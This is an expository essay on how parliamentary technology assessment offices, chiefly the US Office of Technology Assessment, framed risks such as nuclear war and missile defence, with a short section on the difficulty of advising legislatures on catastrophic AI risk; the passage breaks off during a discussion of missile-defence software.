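# How parliamentary technology assessment framed emerging risks, and whether such bodies could advise on catastrophic AI risk

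## What technology assessment is and what it means to frame a risk

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society, done to inform public decisions. Members of the US Congress took up the idea in the 1960s, and in 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to do this work for it. Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995. By then several European parliaments had their own offices doing technology assessment for them, from inside the legislature or at arm's length. EPTA, the network that links these offices, traces their origin to the 1970s, when members of many parliaments wanted balanced and independent information on science and technology.

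A legislature that already holds hearings may still need a technology assessment body, because the experts who testify can have a stake in its decisions. In the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), John Sargent quotes a complaint that Senator Edward Bartlett made in 1963. Bartlett said that the President had the whole scientific community to advise him, while congressional committees often depended on testimony from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money once Congress approved it. In 1972 Representative Chuck Mosher told the House that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts of the executive agencies. He wanted advisers who answered only to Congress, so that members could ask sharper questions and propose better alternatives.

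Technology assessment has no single agreed definition. The 1972 Act gave OTA the basic job of providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Representative Emilio Daddario, who had introduced a bill for such a body in 1967, described technology assessment as policy research that gives the policymaker a balanced appraisal and covers desirable, undesirable and uncertain consequences. Europeans later widened the term. Most of the major European institutes took part in a project, published by the German research academy Europäische Akademie (2004), that defined technology assessment as a scientific, interactive and communicative process that contributes to public and political opinion. The definition left decisions to bodies such as parliaments.

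Most assessments contain a question, a scope, evidence, an account of who is affected, and a set of policy options, which lay out the advantages and drawbacks of possible actions without recommending one. OTA declined on principle to make recommendations, but European offices often make them.

The European group uses a river crossing as its illustration. An engineer plans a bridge, but an assessor first asks whether the crossing needs one or whether a ferry would do, and compares a suspension bridge with a drawbridge only if necessary. The scope might include the towns on both banks but not the port downstream. The evidence would cover traffic, cost, health and the environment, and the affected parties would include the ferry crews. Someone who starts by asking which bridge to build will leave the ferry out of the report.

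### Frames

A frame is a way of defining an issue that determines what the problem is, what counts as evidence and which remedies people consider. In *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) drew together scattered uses of the word and defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, so as to promote a particular understanding of an issue. People use frames to define a problem, name its causes, judge those causes morally and suggest remedies. In his example, American reporters during the cold war picked out certain foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and commended US support for the other side.

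A frame's omissions matter as much as its contents. Entman writes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American elites tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Journalists could then report fairly on the dispute between people who wanted war soon and people who wanted to give sanctions more time, without covering negotiation. A parliamentary office that prides itself on balance can make the same mistake if it weighs positions fairly but considers too few of them.

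### Wording and selection

Some framing works purely through wording. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read descriptions of the programmes in terms of lives saved, and the other in terms of deaths.

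| Version | Certain outcome | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people live: 72% chose this | One-third chance that all 600 live, two-thirds chance that nobody does: 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people die: 22% chose this | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 do: 78% |

The two rows describe identical programmes. If 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, and the gamble also saves 200 people on average.

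In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, people count outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional gain or loss counts for less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so most people take the certain 200 survivors. Similarly, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so the gamble looks better when the outcomes are described as deaths. People also tend to give moderate probabilities too little weight, which strengthens both effects. The percentages come from classroom questionnaires about an imaginary disease, but Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

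They also mention an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked it less when it was described as working in half of cases than when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally likely strains. Advisers often make similar choices of wording when they describe policy options.

Framing by selection changes which facts and considerations reach the reader. Entman cites survey research from 1991 on AIDS policy. A majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Unlike the two wordings of the disease problem, these questions cannot be converted into each other by arithmetic. Entman counts the disease problem as selection too, since "200 saved" draws attention away from the 400 dead.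 But a careful reader of an assessment can correct for that kind of wording, and cannot recover a fact that the assessor left out.

### Where a frame enters an assessment

A framing assumption is a choice someone makes before the analysis starts, such as the question, the scope, the comparison or the burden of proof. Framing power is the ability to make those choices for others.

The best evidence on how such choices work comes from food regulation. *Science in trade disputes related to potential risks* (2004), a Joint Research Centre study for the European Commission by Erik Millstone and four co-authors, compared American and European regulators who had examined the same products and reached opposite conclusions. Officials on each side tended to blame the other side's bad science, but the researchers concluded that the expert committees were answering different questions. Their cases and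 the European institutes' account of their own practice suggest seven points at which framing enters an assessment.

1. Who asks. A minister or committee chair often picks the topic before any analyst has begun. In 1997, after the birth of the cloned sheep Dolly, the Dutch health minister asked the Rathenau Institute, the Dutch parliamentary office, to contribute to the public debate on cloning.
2. The question. A study can start from a technology (genetic engineering), from a part of life (health care) or from a consequence (loss of privacy), and much the same material will come out in a different order of importance.
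3. The boundary, meaning which effects, which people and how many years the study covers. Daddario wanted the emphasis on short-term effects that natural science could measure, with present-day values as the yardstick.
4. The comparison. American regulators compared hormone residues in beef with the hormones that people's own bodies and other foods contain, and found the addition trivial. European authorities did not presume that the residues were safe, and asked for more kinds of studies.
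5. The choice of experts. Early reviews of genetically modified crops leaned on molecular biology. Later ones brought in entomologists and specialists in farm management, who raised other risks.
6. The treatment of uncertainty: how much proof is enough, and what to conclude where there is none.
7. The list of options, which can leave out the ferry or the negotiation.

Choices about uncertainty are the hardest for outsiders to see. The scientific advisers whom Millstone and colleagues interviewed for the Joint Research Centre largely agreed that committees examine a study more severely if it seems to show a risk than if it seems to show none. In 2002 the US National Research Council objected to the phrase "no evidence" in official reviews of modified crops, because it can mean either that tests found nothing or that nobody ran any.

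According to Millstone (2026), the reviewers in the European Food Safety Authority's 2013 assessment of the sweetener aspartame accepted as reliable 62 of the 81 studies that gave no sign of harm and none of the 73 that did. He calls this regulatory capture. These numbers alone do not establish capture, because the studies that found signs of harm may have been worse. Testing this would require judging both groups by the same criteria. Zwanenberg and Millstone (2025) do argue that uneven scrutiny recurs across jurisdictions and decades.

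People inside the system disagree about who should have the power to frame a risk. When British advisers on modified crops had to decide what counts as environmental harm, officials tended to think that the scientists should settle it, while several of the scientists wanted guidance from ministers. In 2003 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations body for food standards, said that policymakers should set such assumptions openly and in advance, in consultation with scientists and other interested parties. Millstone (2025) places science between two sets of value judgements, one that frames the assessment and one that decides what to do with it. Whether an adviser can then be neutral was later disputed in the arguments over biotechnology. Clark Miller, who writes on environmental policy, warns that framing can systematically exclude particular voices, such as those of the poor,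 or particular remedies, such as changes in social behaviour.

### One hormone, two frames

Bovine somatotropin, a hormone that companies can make by genetic engineering, raises cows' milk yield. Treated cows also suffer more mastitis, a painful inflammation of the udder, as American and European authorities both accepted.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked whether the milk could harm the people who drink it. Within that frame, the relevant evidence was the composition of the milk. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Approves Milk-Boosting Drug for Cows* quoted the commissioner, David Kessler, as saying there was "virtually no difference" between milk from treated and untreated cows. The FDA could approve or refuse the drug, require labels or not, and monitor it afterwards. In 1993 it approved the drug without labels and continued to monitor it. The agency knew about the mastitis but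 discounted it as having no direct bearing on consumers, and American officials classed it as a matter of herd management. Mastitis could still count as a consumer safety issue through antibiotic residues in milk, and the FDA's *Bovine Somatotropin (bST)* page lists a 2013 safety report that covers both.

The European Commission asked one committee about the hormone's effects on human health and another about its effects on animal welfare. Both reported in March 1999. The health committee found signs of a possible hazard but could not estimate its likelihood or severity, a finding that might have justified a temporary ban. The welfare committee concluded that the hormone causes "substantially and very significantly poorer welfare" in cows. Because of the welfare finding, the European Union banned the hormone's use indefinitely. It did not ban imports of milk from treated cows, which is consistent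 with concern for the cows rather than the safety of the milk.

The European and American findings differed somewhat. The European committee also found foot and reproductive disorders, whereas the Los Angeles Times' *Cow Hormone Gets Another Endorsement* (1991) reported that OTA had found no risk to human or animal health. Americans also considered cow health, which was part of the remit of a panel that the US NIH convened in 1990, along with milk safety. But both sides accepted the mastitis finding, which weighed heavily in one frame and hardly at all in the other.

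Economists asked instead about the hormone's economic effects. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) expected these to depend largely on how flexible the government's milk price supports were. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1991 report, *U.S. Dairy Industry at a Crossroad*, likewise modelled the hormone's impact on farms under alternative dairy policies. This framing made reform of price supports an option, which a review of milk safety or cow welfare would not have done.

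### Timing, and the case of catastrophic AI risk

Timing limits what any of these frames can achieve. In 1980 the science-policy scholar David Collingridge described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but knows too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are plain, control has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the difficulty of late control to the groups that have grown up around the technology and want it to continue. The food advisers in the European study had faced both problems. They could study real patterns of use only after a product had reached the market, and by then, one of them said, a ban would probably need stronger evidence than the original approval did.

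Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, observe that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with Collingridge's answer to it. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes society can still correct, which means keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones.

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control, through misuse, accident or systems acting against their operators. This kind of advice is hard to give on such a risk. There are no past cases from which to estimate a frequency, and experts' probability estimates differ widely. The companies that build the systems hold much of the key evidence, a problem similar to the one Bartlett complained about in 1963. Daddario wanted assessors to concentrate on consequences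 that they could predict "with a useful degree of probability", which would exclude most of the subject. Collingridge's advice to stay able to correct mistakes fails if a mistake is irreversible. A legislature would therefore have to decide on thin evidence, and its conclusion would depend far more on assumptions about who must prove what than it did for a milk hormone.

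## 1966 to 1979: Congress creates OTA and disputes who sets its questions

The term "technology assessment" first appeared in an October 1966 report by a House subcommittee under Emilio Daddario. The subcommittee listed harms from new technology, including toxic pesticides, radioactive waste, lost jobs and the invasion of privacy by computer data banks. It concluded that Congress needed an early-warning system for both the good and the bad results. *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, a Congressional Research Service study (Hahn and Chalk 1972), traces how that idea became law. In 1967 Daddario wrote that technology assessment should ideally be "a system to ask the right questions and obtain correct and timely answers". He did not settle who would decide which questions were right, and much of the argument over the next five years was about who should.

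### Experts, the public or members of Congress

*Public Participation and Technology Assessment*, a survey of the legislative history, compares the different answers two national academies gave the subcommittee in 1969 about who should take part in assessments. The National Academy of Engineering wanted task forces of experts who would hear from the affected parties but not represent them. Its panel thought that experts with varied interests would cancel out one another's biases. The National Academy of Sciences wanted the process open to any interested group, with stand-ins for people too scattered or too weak to organise. Harold Green, a law professor, rejected assessment by experts altogether. He argued that the public should weigh costs against benefits through its elected representatives, and that the real problem was making sure somebody presented the risks to Congress forcefully enough.

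Daddario's 1967 bill gave all five seats on the governing board to members of the public. Later drafts gave them seven seats of thirteen, then six, then four of eleven. On 8 February 1972 Representative Jack Brooks persuaded the House to remove the remaining public seats. He argued that the President would appoint the public members and could therefore control a body meant to free Congress from dependence on the executive branch. Brooks's amendment put ten members of Congress on the board and took away the director's power to begin studies. It passed by 29 votes to 19, and the House then passed the bill by 256 to 118.

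In the Senate hearings a month later, Brooks said that Congress could not "allow any staff member to initiate activities". He also wanted the board's seats divided according to each party's strength in Congress. Senator Edward Kennedy agreed that only members of Congress should sit on the board, but he thought a director of standing should be able to start some studies. Representative Chuck Mosher, a Republican, wanted equal numbers from each party. The senators kept Brooks's all-congressional board, adopted Mosher's equal split, and let the director start studies in consultation with the board. They added an advisory council to make up for the lost public seats. President Nixon signed the bill on 13 October 1972.

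### Who controlled the questions under the 1972 Act

*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* declared that the U.S. Congress needed "competent, unbiased information" on the effects of technology, to use as "one factor" in its decisions. The Act did not define "unbiased" and relied instead on dividing control over OTA's work.

| Who | Power over OTA's studies | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Committee chairs | Could request a study for themselves, or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members | The board decided which studies went ahead |
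| The OTA board (six senators, six representatives) | Could request studies; set policy; appointed and could dismiss the director | Three members from each party in each house, so neither party could win a vote alone |
| The director | Could start a study in consultation with the board | Sat on the board without a vote |
| The advisory council (ten members of the public and two heads of congressional agencies) | Could review studies and recommend changes | Only when the board asked |

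An ordinary member of Congress had no right to request a study. The board's equal split between the parties did not extend to requests. Committee chairs come from the majority party, and Democrats controlled the House until OTA's last months. A senior Republican on a House committee who wanted a study had to go through a Democratic chair or persuade the board.

The Act also required federal agencies to give OTA the information it requested. OTA's staff could not require private companies to do so, although a majority of the board could vote to subpoena witnesses and documents.

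### The crisis of 1977

OTA began work in January 1974 with former congressman Daddario as its director. Kennedy was the board's first chairman, and he held the post again in 1977 because it alternated between the two houses. According to OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1977* (1978), Daddario announced his resignation on 18 May that year, the Republican senator Richard Schweiker left the board on 14 June, and Representative Marjorie Holt, its Republican vice chairman, left on 1 July.

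Holt complained that Kennedy dominated the office, according to *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation. A New York Times columnist made a similar charge. Erica Goldman's *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, adds that board members had their own aides working inside OTA. If so, the equal split on the board offered less protection than it seemed to, because those aides could influence a draft or an appointment without a board vote.

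Kennedy's influence on OTA's conclusions is harder to establish. The journalist Donald Lambro, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, wrote in 1980 that OTA concentrated on issues that concerned Kennedy and always agreed with his views. Critics on the left called the office a rubber stamp for the White House, too timid to take on controversial subjects. OTA's August 1977 analysis of President Carter's energy plan only partly supports that criticism. Its analysts accepted Carter's account of the energy crisis, but they expected fuel supplies to fall short of the plan's targets and found nothing in the plan to protect poor drivers from higher gasoline prices.

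Congress responded by limiting OTA to 130 staff, after the number had reached 151 in the 1977 budget year. OTA's acting director expected to rely more on outside help because of the limit, and the office was already using over 450 consultants and some 230 contractors. Still, a House subcommittee that held hearings on OTA in 1977 and 1978 concluded that its work was essential and that no other congressional agency could duplicate it.

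The advisory council could not settle the dispute. Daddario told that subcommittee that Congress had created the council in a hurry and left its role "ill-defined". In its summary for 1977, the council wrote that it would have to improve its activities "if it is to justify its existence". Its members had full-time jobs elsewhere and struggled to attend board meetings. They spent part of the year planning an evaluation of OTA's management, then put it off because the board also wanted them to screen 219 nominees for director.

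### Peterson's list

The board chose Russell Peterson, a former governor of Delaware who had spent 26 years at the chemical company du Pont. He took over in January 1978. The board had already agreed to reserve about a quarter of OTA's study budget for long-term subjects that might not concern Congress yet. Peterson went further and tried to draw up a national list of the questions that mattered most.

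The Office of Technology Assessment's *OTA Develops Priority List to Guide Assessment Activity* (1978) describes how the agency drew up its list. Peterson's staff asked some 4,500 people and organisations for suggestions and received more than 1,400. They took over 2,800 more from published work and added some of their own, for a total of 4,293 topics. They combined these into 286, then chose a short list by likely effect on the future quality of life. Water supply ranked first, the world's food second, "Peace Technology" seventh and the impact of microprocessors on society tenth.

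Kennedy called the list "the most important work OTA has done to date". On 3 October 1978 the board approved seven new studies, including one on the effects of nuclear war and one on applied genetics. Six came from Peterson's list, and the seventh, on solar power satellites, came from a committee request. The board still formally decided which studies to approve, but the director now had much more say over which proposals it considered.

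Warner reports that some members of Congress accused Peterson of concentrating on long-range studies and neglecting what committees needed. In Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise*, Will Rinehart writes that Congress disliked his direction. Kennedy's praise appeared in OTA's own newsletter, so it is weak evidence of what other members thought. Peterson left after about a year. Under Daddario, members had complained that OTA produced too many short analyses. The Act asked for early indications of a technology's effects, but the committees that used OTA had bills to vote on, so a director who served one need well would disappoint people who cared about the other.

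### Gibbons's settlement

John Gibbons became director in 1979 and stayed out of the fight over the agenda as far as he could. The board's congressional members still approved the studies, but they stepped back from hiring staff and choosing advisory panels.

Gibbons also refused to endorse legislation, and OTA's reports kept to policy options, which OTA had already been publishing before he arrived. OTA's leaders chose this neutrality and could have abandoned it, since the 1972 Act did not require it. The Act allowed the board to issue recommendations by majority vote, and Hahn and Chalk had expected OTA to send its reports to committees "with or without recommendation, as appropriate".

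The third part of the settlement was to seat opposed interests on the same advisory panel. A panel might include scientists, engineers, and people from industry, labour and consumer groups. This went against the engineers' 1969 advice to keep affected parties off the assessing body, but OTA kept some of the distance they wanted because its own staff wrote the work and the panel criticised it.

OTA's reputation recovered. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* lists a 1977 article headed "OTA Caught in Partisan Crossfire" and one from 1988 headed "OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player". Rinehart quotes a 1991 project by two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, which found OTA "considered highly credible by members of both parties". The project gave much of the credit to OTA not taking firm stands on policy.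 These judgements do not show whether OTA had asked the right questions.

### One study from start to finish

Warner's paper contains a detailed account of how OTA worked by 1984, when it was producing 15 to 20 full reports a year.

A study usually began with conversations between OTA and committee staff. The committee chair made the formal request, but the idea often came from OTA. One Senate aide told Warner that the office did not "just sit around and wait for the phone to ring" and was continually lobbying legislators to ask for studies. An internal OTA committee then screened the proposal, considering how much Congress wanted the study, who had a stake in the subject and who might sit on the panel.

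Next the proposal went to the OTA board. The board required the subject to be a national issue, or likely to become one, with significant policy options. It also considered whether the technology's effects would be substantial, imminent and possibly irreversible, and whether OTA could add something that others could not. In practice, the board's meetings averaged less than an hour and it usually approved the director's requests by acclamation, because OTA's staff and the members' aides had settled any differences beforehand.

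The director then assigned a small team, typically a full-time project director, a senior analyst and a research assistant. The team convened an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, which usually met three times, and contracted out large parts of the research to universities and companies. As many as 75 to 100 outside reviewers might comment on the draft, including government agencies and private groups with a stake in the result. The team decided which criticisms to accept.

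The final draft went to the director with a memo that listed the panellists, the contractors, the main criticisms and OTA's replies to them. If he approved the draft, the board had about two weeks to review it before publication. A report ran to 200 or 300 pages, cost $500,000 on average and took one to two years. For example, the board approved the solar power satellite study in October 1978, and OTA expected to finish it in May 1980.

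Warner was critical of OTA, but he judged its quality controls as careful as those of the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, and the Congressional Budget Office. However, these controls mostly applied after the question had been set. The panel first met once the board had approved the study, and the reviewers saw only a draft. An industry or consumer representative who thought OTA was asking the wrong question could say so, but by then the staff had written the proposal and the members' aides had agreed to it.

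Any member of Congress could also ask for a background paper, which OTA could publish without the board's approval. From 1979 the director could spend up to $30,000 on an issue on his own authority. OTA's 1984 paper on missile defence cost $29,700, and the dispute over it tested the whole arrangement for deciding what OTA studied.

### Neutrality as a strategy

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues that experts' political behavior depends on the structure of the institution they serve. On this theory, neutrality worked for OTA less because of its experts' personal virtue or scientific training than because they served many competing masters. An adviser to a president can do well by being loyal to one person. An adviser to Congress serves two parties, two houses and dozens of committees, several of which can damage the adviser's budget or reputation.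 Siding with one of them makes enemies at once, and the ally gained may be out of power after the next election. The safest course is to be useful to all of them and take no side.

Bimber's main evidence is the history of OTA's dealings with Congress. He compares OTA with the Congressional Budget Office, the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, the three other agencies that advised Congress. All four answered to many politicians, so the comparison can show whether neutrality recurs under those conditions, but not what the same experts would have done if they had answered to only one. For that, the theory has to rely on studies of advisers in the executive branch.

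The events of 1977 partly support his theory. OTA lost Republican members of its board once it looked like one senator's office, and it regained support from both parties after Gibbons made a point of taking no side. But Daddario, Peterson and Gibbons ran the office differently under the same Act and with the same evenly split board, so that structure alone cannot explain why OTA's conduct changed in 1979. The most natural revision to the theory is that the structure causes a partisan office to lose support, and that an office may need to lose support before it becomes neutral. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because an office that is still partisan might simply not have changed yet.

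Neutrality also had drawbacks. Rinehart quotes the historian Gregory Kunkle, who wrote in 1995 that OTA had earned its unbiased reputation by avoiding controversies and so risked "becoming invisible". Few members disliked the office, but few would fight for it either, which counted against it when Congress looked for cuts that year. If Bimber is right, an office that survives by offending nobody also has a reason to avoid questions that a powerful member would rather leave alone, and readers of its balanced reports could not tell which questions it had avoided.

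## 1979 to 1994: How OTA assessed possible catastrophes

From 1979 OTA studied several disasters that had never happened, including a nuclear war between the superpowers, the collapse of a missile defence during a Soviet attack, and the release of anthrax over a city. With no past cases to count, its analysts had to decide what to use as evidence. Congress, the Pentagon and OTA itself set limits on what the studies could cover and what the public could read.

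### Nuclear war in four cases

The first of these studies grew out of an earlier check of Pentagon casualty estimates. In the mid-1970s, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee surprisingly low estimates of the casualties in a limited nuclear war, and the committee asked OTA to check them. According to Physics Today's *An assessment of the effects of nuclear war*, OTA concluded that the Pentagon had made unreasonable assumptions. In a letter that OTA published, the committee later credited this check with "substantially improved analyses" at the Defense Department. The committee wanted a fuller study as background for its work on SALT II, a treaty to limit American and Soviet nuclear weapons.

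The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) examined what a war between the United States and the Soviet Union would do to the people, economies and societies of both countries. The committee hoped it would put "abstract measures of strategic power into more comprehensible terms". OTA left out the effects on military power and did not estimate how likely a war was. Its analysts worked through four hypothetical attacks by each country on the other.

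| Attack | Immediate deaths |
|---|---|
| One city, Detroit or Leningrad | 220,000 to 2.5 million |
| Oil refineries, with ten missiles | About 5 million Americans, or about 1 million Soviet citizens |
| Missile silos, bomber bases and submarine bases | Under 1% to 11% of Americans (up to 20 million); under 1% to 5% of Soviet citizens |
| Military and economic targets, with much of the arsenal | 35% to 77% of Americans (70 to 160 million); 20% to 40% of Soviet citizens |

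The ranges come from differing assumptions. For a single city, the estimated toll varied more than tenfold depending on the size of the weapon, the height of the explosion, the weather and the time of day. The refinery figures assume that the bombs burst in the air. When the analysts assumed ground bursts instead, and put everyone in the best fallout shelter within two miles of home, American deaths fell by a third. They had no data on the housing near Soviet refineries, so they calculated deaths for both extremes, about 1.5 million if people there lived in houses and about 800,000 if they lived in apartment blocks.

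For the two largest attacks, OTA used calculations by executive agencies and reported how far they differed. This showed the committee how much the estimates depended on assumptions that a single official figure would have hidden. In the attack on military bases, nearly all the deaths would come from fallout, so the estimates differed mostly because of assumptions about shelter and where people live.

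OTA's most important finding was that the effects of nuclear war that nobody could calculate were "at least as important" as those that analysts had tried to calculate. Military planners wanted to be sure of destroying a target, so they counted only the damage they could predict. They could predict blast, but fire depends on the weather and on how houses are built, so they discounted it, even though they had no reason to think it would do little damage. This was prudent in a war plan but misleading to citizens, because it made the official figure closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

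Some effects of a nuclear war, such as fires, disease and a shortage of medical care, would certainly occur, but nobody could say how large they would be. Others, such as the break-up of the state or irreversible ecological damage, might not occur at all. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cited a 1975 report in which the National Academy of Sciences thought a 30% to 70% loss of ozone was possible. OTA suspected that this estimate was too alarming but did not rule out serious ecological harm.

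The future of the economy was just as uncertain. Survivors could live for a while on supplies left from before the war. If production caught up with consumption and wear before those supplies ran out, the economy could begin to recover. Otherwise, each year would be poorer than the last. OTA said it could not predict which would happen, because the outcome depended on political and social organisation as much as on physical damage.

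OTA also feared that a list of possibilities would not convey what survivors would face, so it commissioned a work of fiction by Nan Randall and printed it as an appendix. The story is set in Charlottesville, Virginia, after a war in which the city escapes direct damage. It provides the kind of concrete detail that the committee had asked for, but it follows only one of very many possible paths, and readers may well remember it better than the ranges. OTA could not find enough information for a matching account of a Soviet city.

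OTA set out the main points in dispute over civil defence without judging them. It assumed that nobody would evacuate the cities before an attack, because assuming otherwise would have required forecasting the crisis that led to the war. The report recommended no policy, but people used it to argue for one. Warner writes that it supplied much of the technical information in *Freeze!*, a book against the arms race by Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield.

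### Ashton Carter's paper on missile defence

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for research towards "eliminating the threat posed by strategic nuclear missiles". The Pentagon turned this into the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which newspapers called Star Wars. OTA expected Congress to ask about it and commissioned a paper from a former employee, Ashton Carter, then a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. (In 2015 he became Secretary of Defense.)

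*Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) covered only lasers, particle beams and similar weapons that would strike Soviet missiles from space while their engines were still burning. A missile is easiest to destroy at that stage because it is hot, easy to see and still carrying all its warheads, sometimes ten of them. After a few minutes it begins to release the warheads, and perhaps decoys, which are much harder to stop.

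Carter conceded that in this subject "unknown or unspecified factors outweigh what is known". No design existed to evaluate, but he argued that some properties would hold for any design and could be enough for a judgement. One example was the time the defence would have while a missile's rockets burned. The American MX missile burned for about three minutes and the Soviet SS-18 for about five. Studies for the Defense Department had found that a missile the size of the MX could finish in under a minute if it carried a quarter less payload. It would then stop burning inside the atmosphere, which some of the beams could not penetrate. The Soviet Union could therefore shorten the time available to the defence with rockets that engineers already knew how to build.

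He asked whether the weapons could give American cities perfect or near-perfect protection, and whether they could achieve something more modest that some experts would still value. His best-known verdict was that the prospect of near-perfect protection was "so remote" that it should not be "the basis of public expectation or national policy".

Senators Larry Pressler, a Republican, and Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, had asked OTA to publish the paper in time for a hearing. Pressler released it on 24 April 1984, and the next day Gibbons read long passages of it to the Foreign Relations Committee. On 4 June Deputy Secretary of Defense William Taft asked OTA to withdraw it. The Defense Department cited "numerous errors" and "false conclusions".

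Gibbons asked three outsiders to review the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms: the physicist Charles Townes, the retired Air Force general Glenn Kent and the former Under Secretary of Defense William Perry. They praised the paper and advised him not to withdraw it, and OTA did not. Warner, who set out the case against OTA for the Heritage Foundation that November, replied that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence and that Townes had publicly opposed SDI. Carter's acknowledgements give this some support, because he thanked Kent there for his help with the paper, so at least one reviewer was not a complete outsider.

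Warner also criticized OTA's choice of author and its handling of the paper. Carter had worked with the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigned against SDI, and Warner thought OTA should never have hired him. The OTA board had not reviewed the paper, because background papers did not need its approval. Warner reports that OTA's advisory council told Gibbons not to publish anything similarly flawed.

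The most serious complaint was about secrecy. Carter held high security clearances, and scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory had briefed him on a secret X-ray laser. OTA showed the draft informally to an Army official, who warned that it contained sensitive material belonging to the Department of Energy and the SDI office. According to Warner, OTA did not ask either body to clear the draft. Carter argued that the important physics had been public for years and that the programme was too young for classified details to matter. A Defense Department inquiry found no deliberate wrongdoing by Pentagon staff, and the FBI did not investigate because neither the board nor an agency had asked it to. OTA and the Pentagon then began drafting a standard clearance procedure.

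Warner supports his procedural criticisms much better than his technical ones. He names three groups of scientists who criticised the paper on technical grounds but does not describe any of the errors they alleged. He also complains, fairly, that commentators mistook a contractor's opinion for OTA's official finding. OTA's preface explained that a background paper was not a full assessment, but few people would have remembered that after the director had read the paper aloud to a Senate committee.

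Much of the quarrel was about which of Carter's tests mattered. Warner presents the "so remote" verdict as covering any successful defence with beam weapons, although Carter had judged perfect and imperfect defences separately. Reagan had spoken of eliminating the threat, so near-perfect protection was a fair test of his speech, but not of the aims of supporters who only wanted to make a Soviet attack less certain of success. Warner proposed hiring contractors with opposing views on clearly controversial subjects and printing an agency's comments alongside a report that used its information, which would have helped readers see the difference between these aims. He also proposed letting advisory panels veto a report they thought biased, which would have given a determined panel a way to suppress it.

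Before the paper came out, Senator Ted Stevens, a Republican on the board, had warned that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA by taking up such partisan subjects. He said this on 22 March 1984, at the meeting where the board ordered a full assessment of missile defence.

### The 1988 report on the Strategic Defense Initiative

Congress next required OTA, in the act that funded the government for the 1986 budget year, to determine whether SDI was technologically feasible. OTA also had to determine whether the system could survive and function after a surprise attack by "an aggressor possessing comparable technology". An accompanying report added the question of whether the software was feasible.

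Warner had complained that an earlier advisory panel had four critics of SDI for every sympathiser. He could not easily have said the same of the panel that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) assembled for *SDI* (1988), which included executives from the defence contractors Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas and scientists from the weapons laboratories. It also included David Parnas, a computer scientist who argued that nobody could build trustworthy software for SDI. One member became chief scientist of the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office that ran the programme.

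By then SDIO had scaled down its public aims. It told OTA that neither the office nor Reagan had ever sought a leakproof shield. It planned to deploy the defence in three phases. In the first, hundreds of satellites would each carry about ten small rockets to hit rising missiles, and thousands of ground-based rockets would attack warheads in space. OTA thought this phase might be possible between 1995 and 2000, on very optimistic assumptions, and would stop from a few to a modest fraction of Soviet warheads.

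SDIO objected that counting warheads understated the value of the system, because the defence could choose which targets to save. OTA explained this with an example in which 2,000 warheads are heading for 1,000 targets and the defence has 1,000 perfect interceptors. In the example, 500 of the targets face one warhead each and the other 500 face three each.

- If it fires at random, it stops each warhead with a probability of one half. A target facing one warhead survives half the time and a target facing three survives one time in eight, so about 312 targets survive.
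- If it covers the 500 lightly attacked targets first, it has 500 interceptors left, enough to save 166 of the others, and 666 targets survive.

This method lets the same interceptors save twice as many targets, but OTA noted that it suits missile silos and command posts, which are small and scattered, and does little for a city. It also fails if sensors cannot tell warheads from decoys. By its choice of measure, SDIO had changed the purpose of the defence from protecting people to protecting weapons.

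Because the law used the phrase "comparable technology", OTA had to consider what would happen if both countries had similar weapons in orbit. SDIO had assumed that American technology would stay ahead, and OTA found that neither the office nor its contractors had seriously studied the case where both sides were equally equipped. OTA warned that in that situation each side might have a strong reason to strike first at the other's defences.

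### Software that nobody could realistically test

A battle would leave people almost no time to intervene, so computers would have to track hundreds of thousands of objects, tell missiles from debris, choose targets and fire. OTA concentrated on the software that would manage the battle because nothing could make up for its failure, whereas other equipment might make up for a software failure in one kind of sensor.

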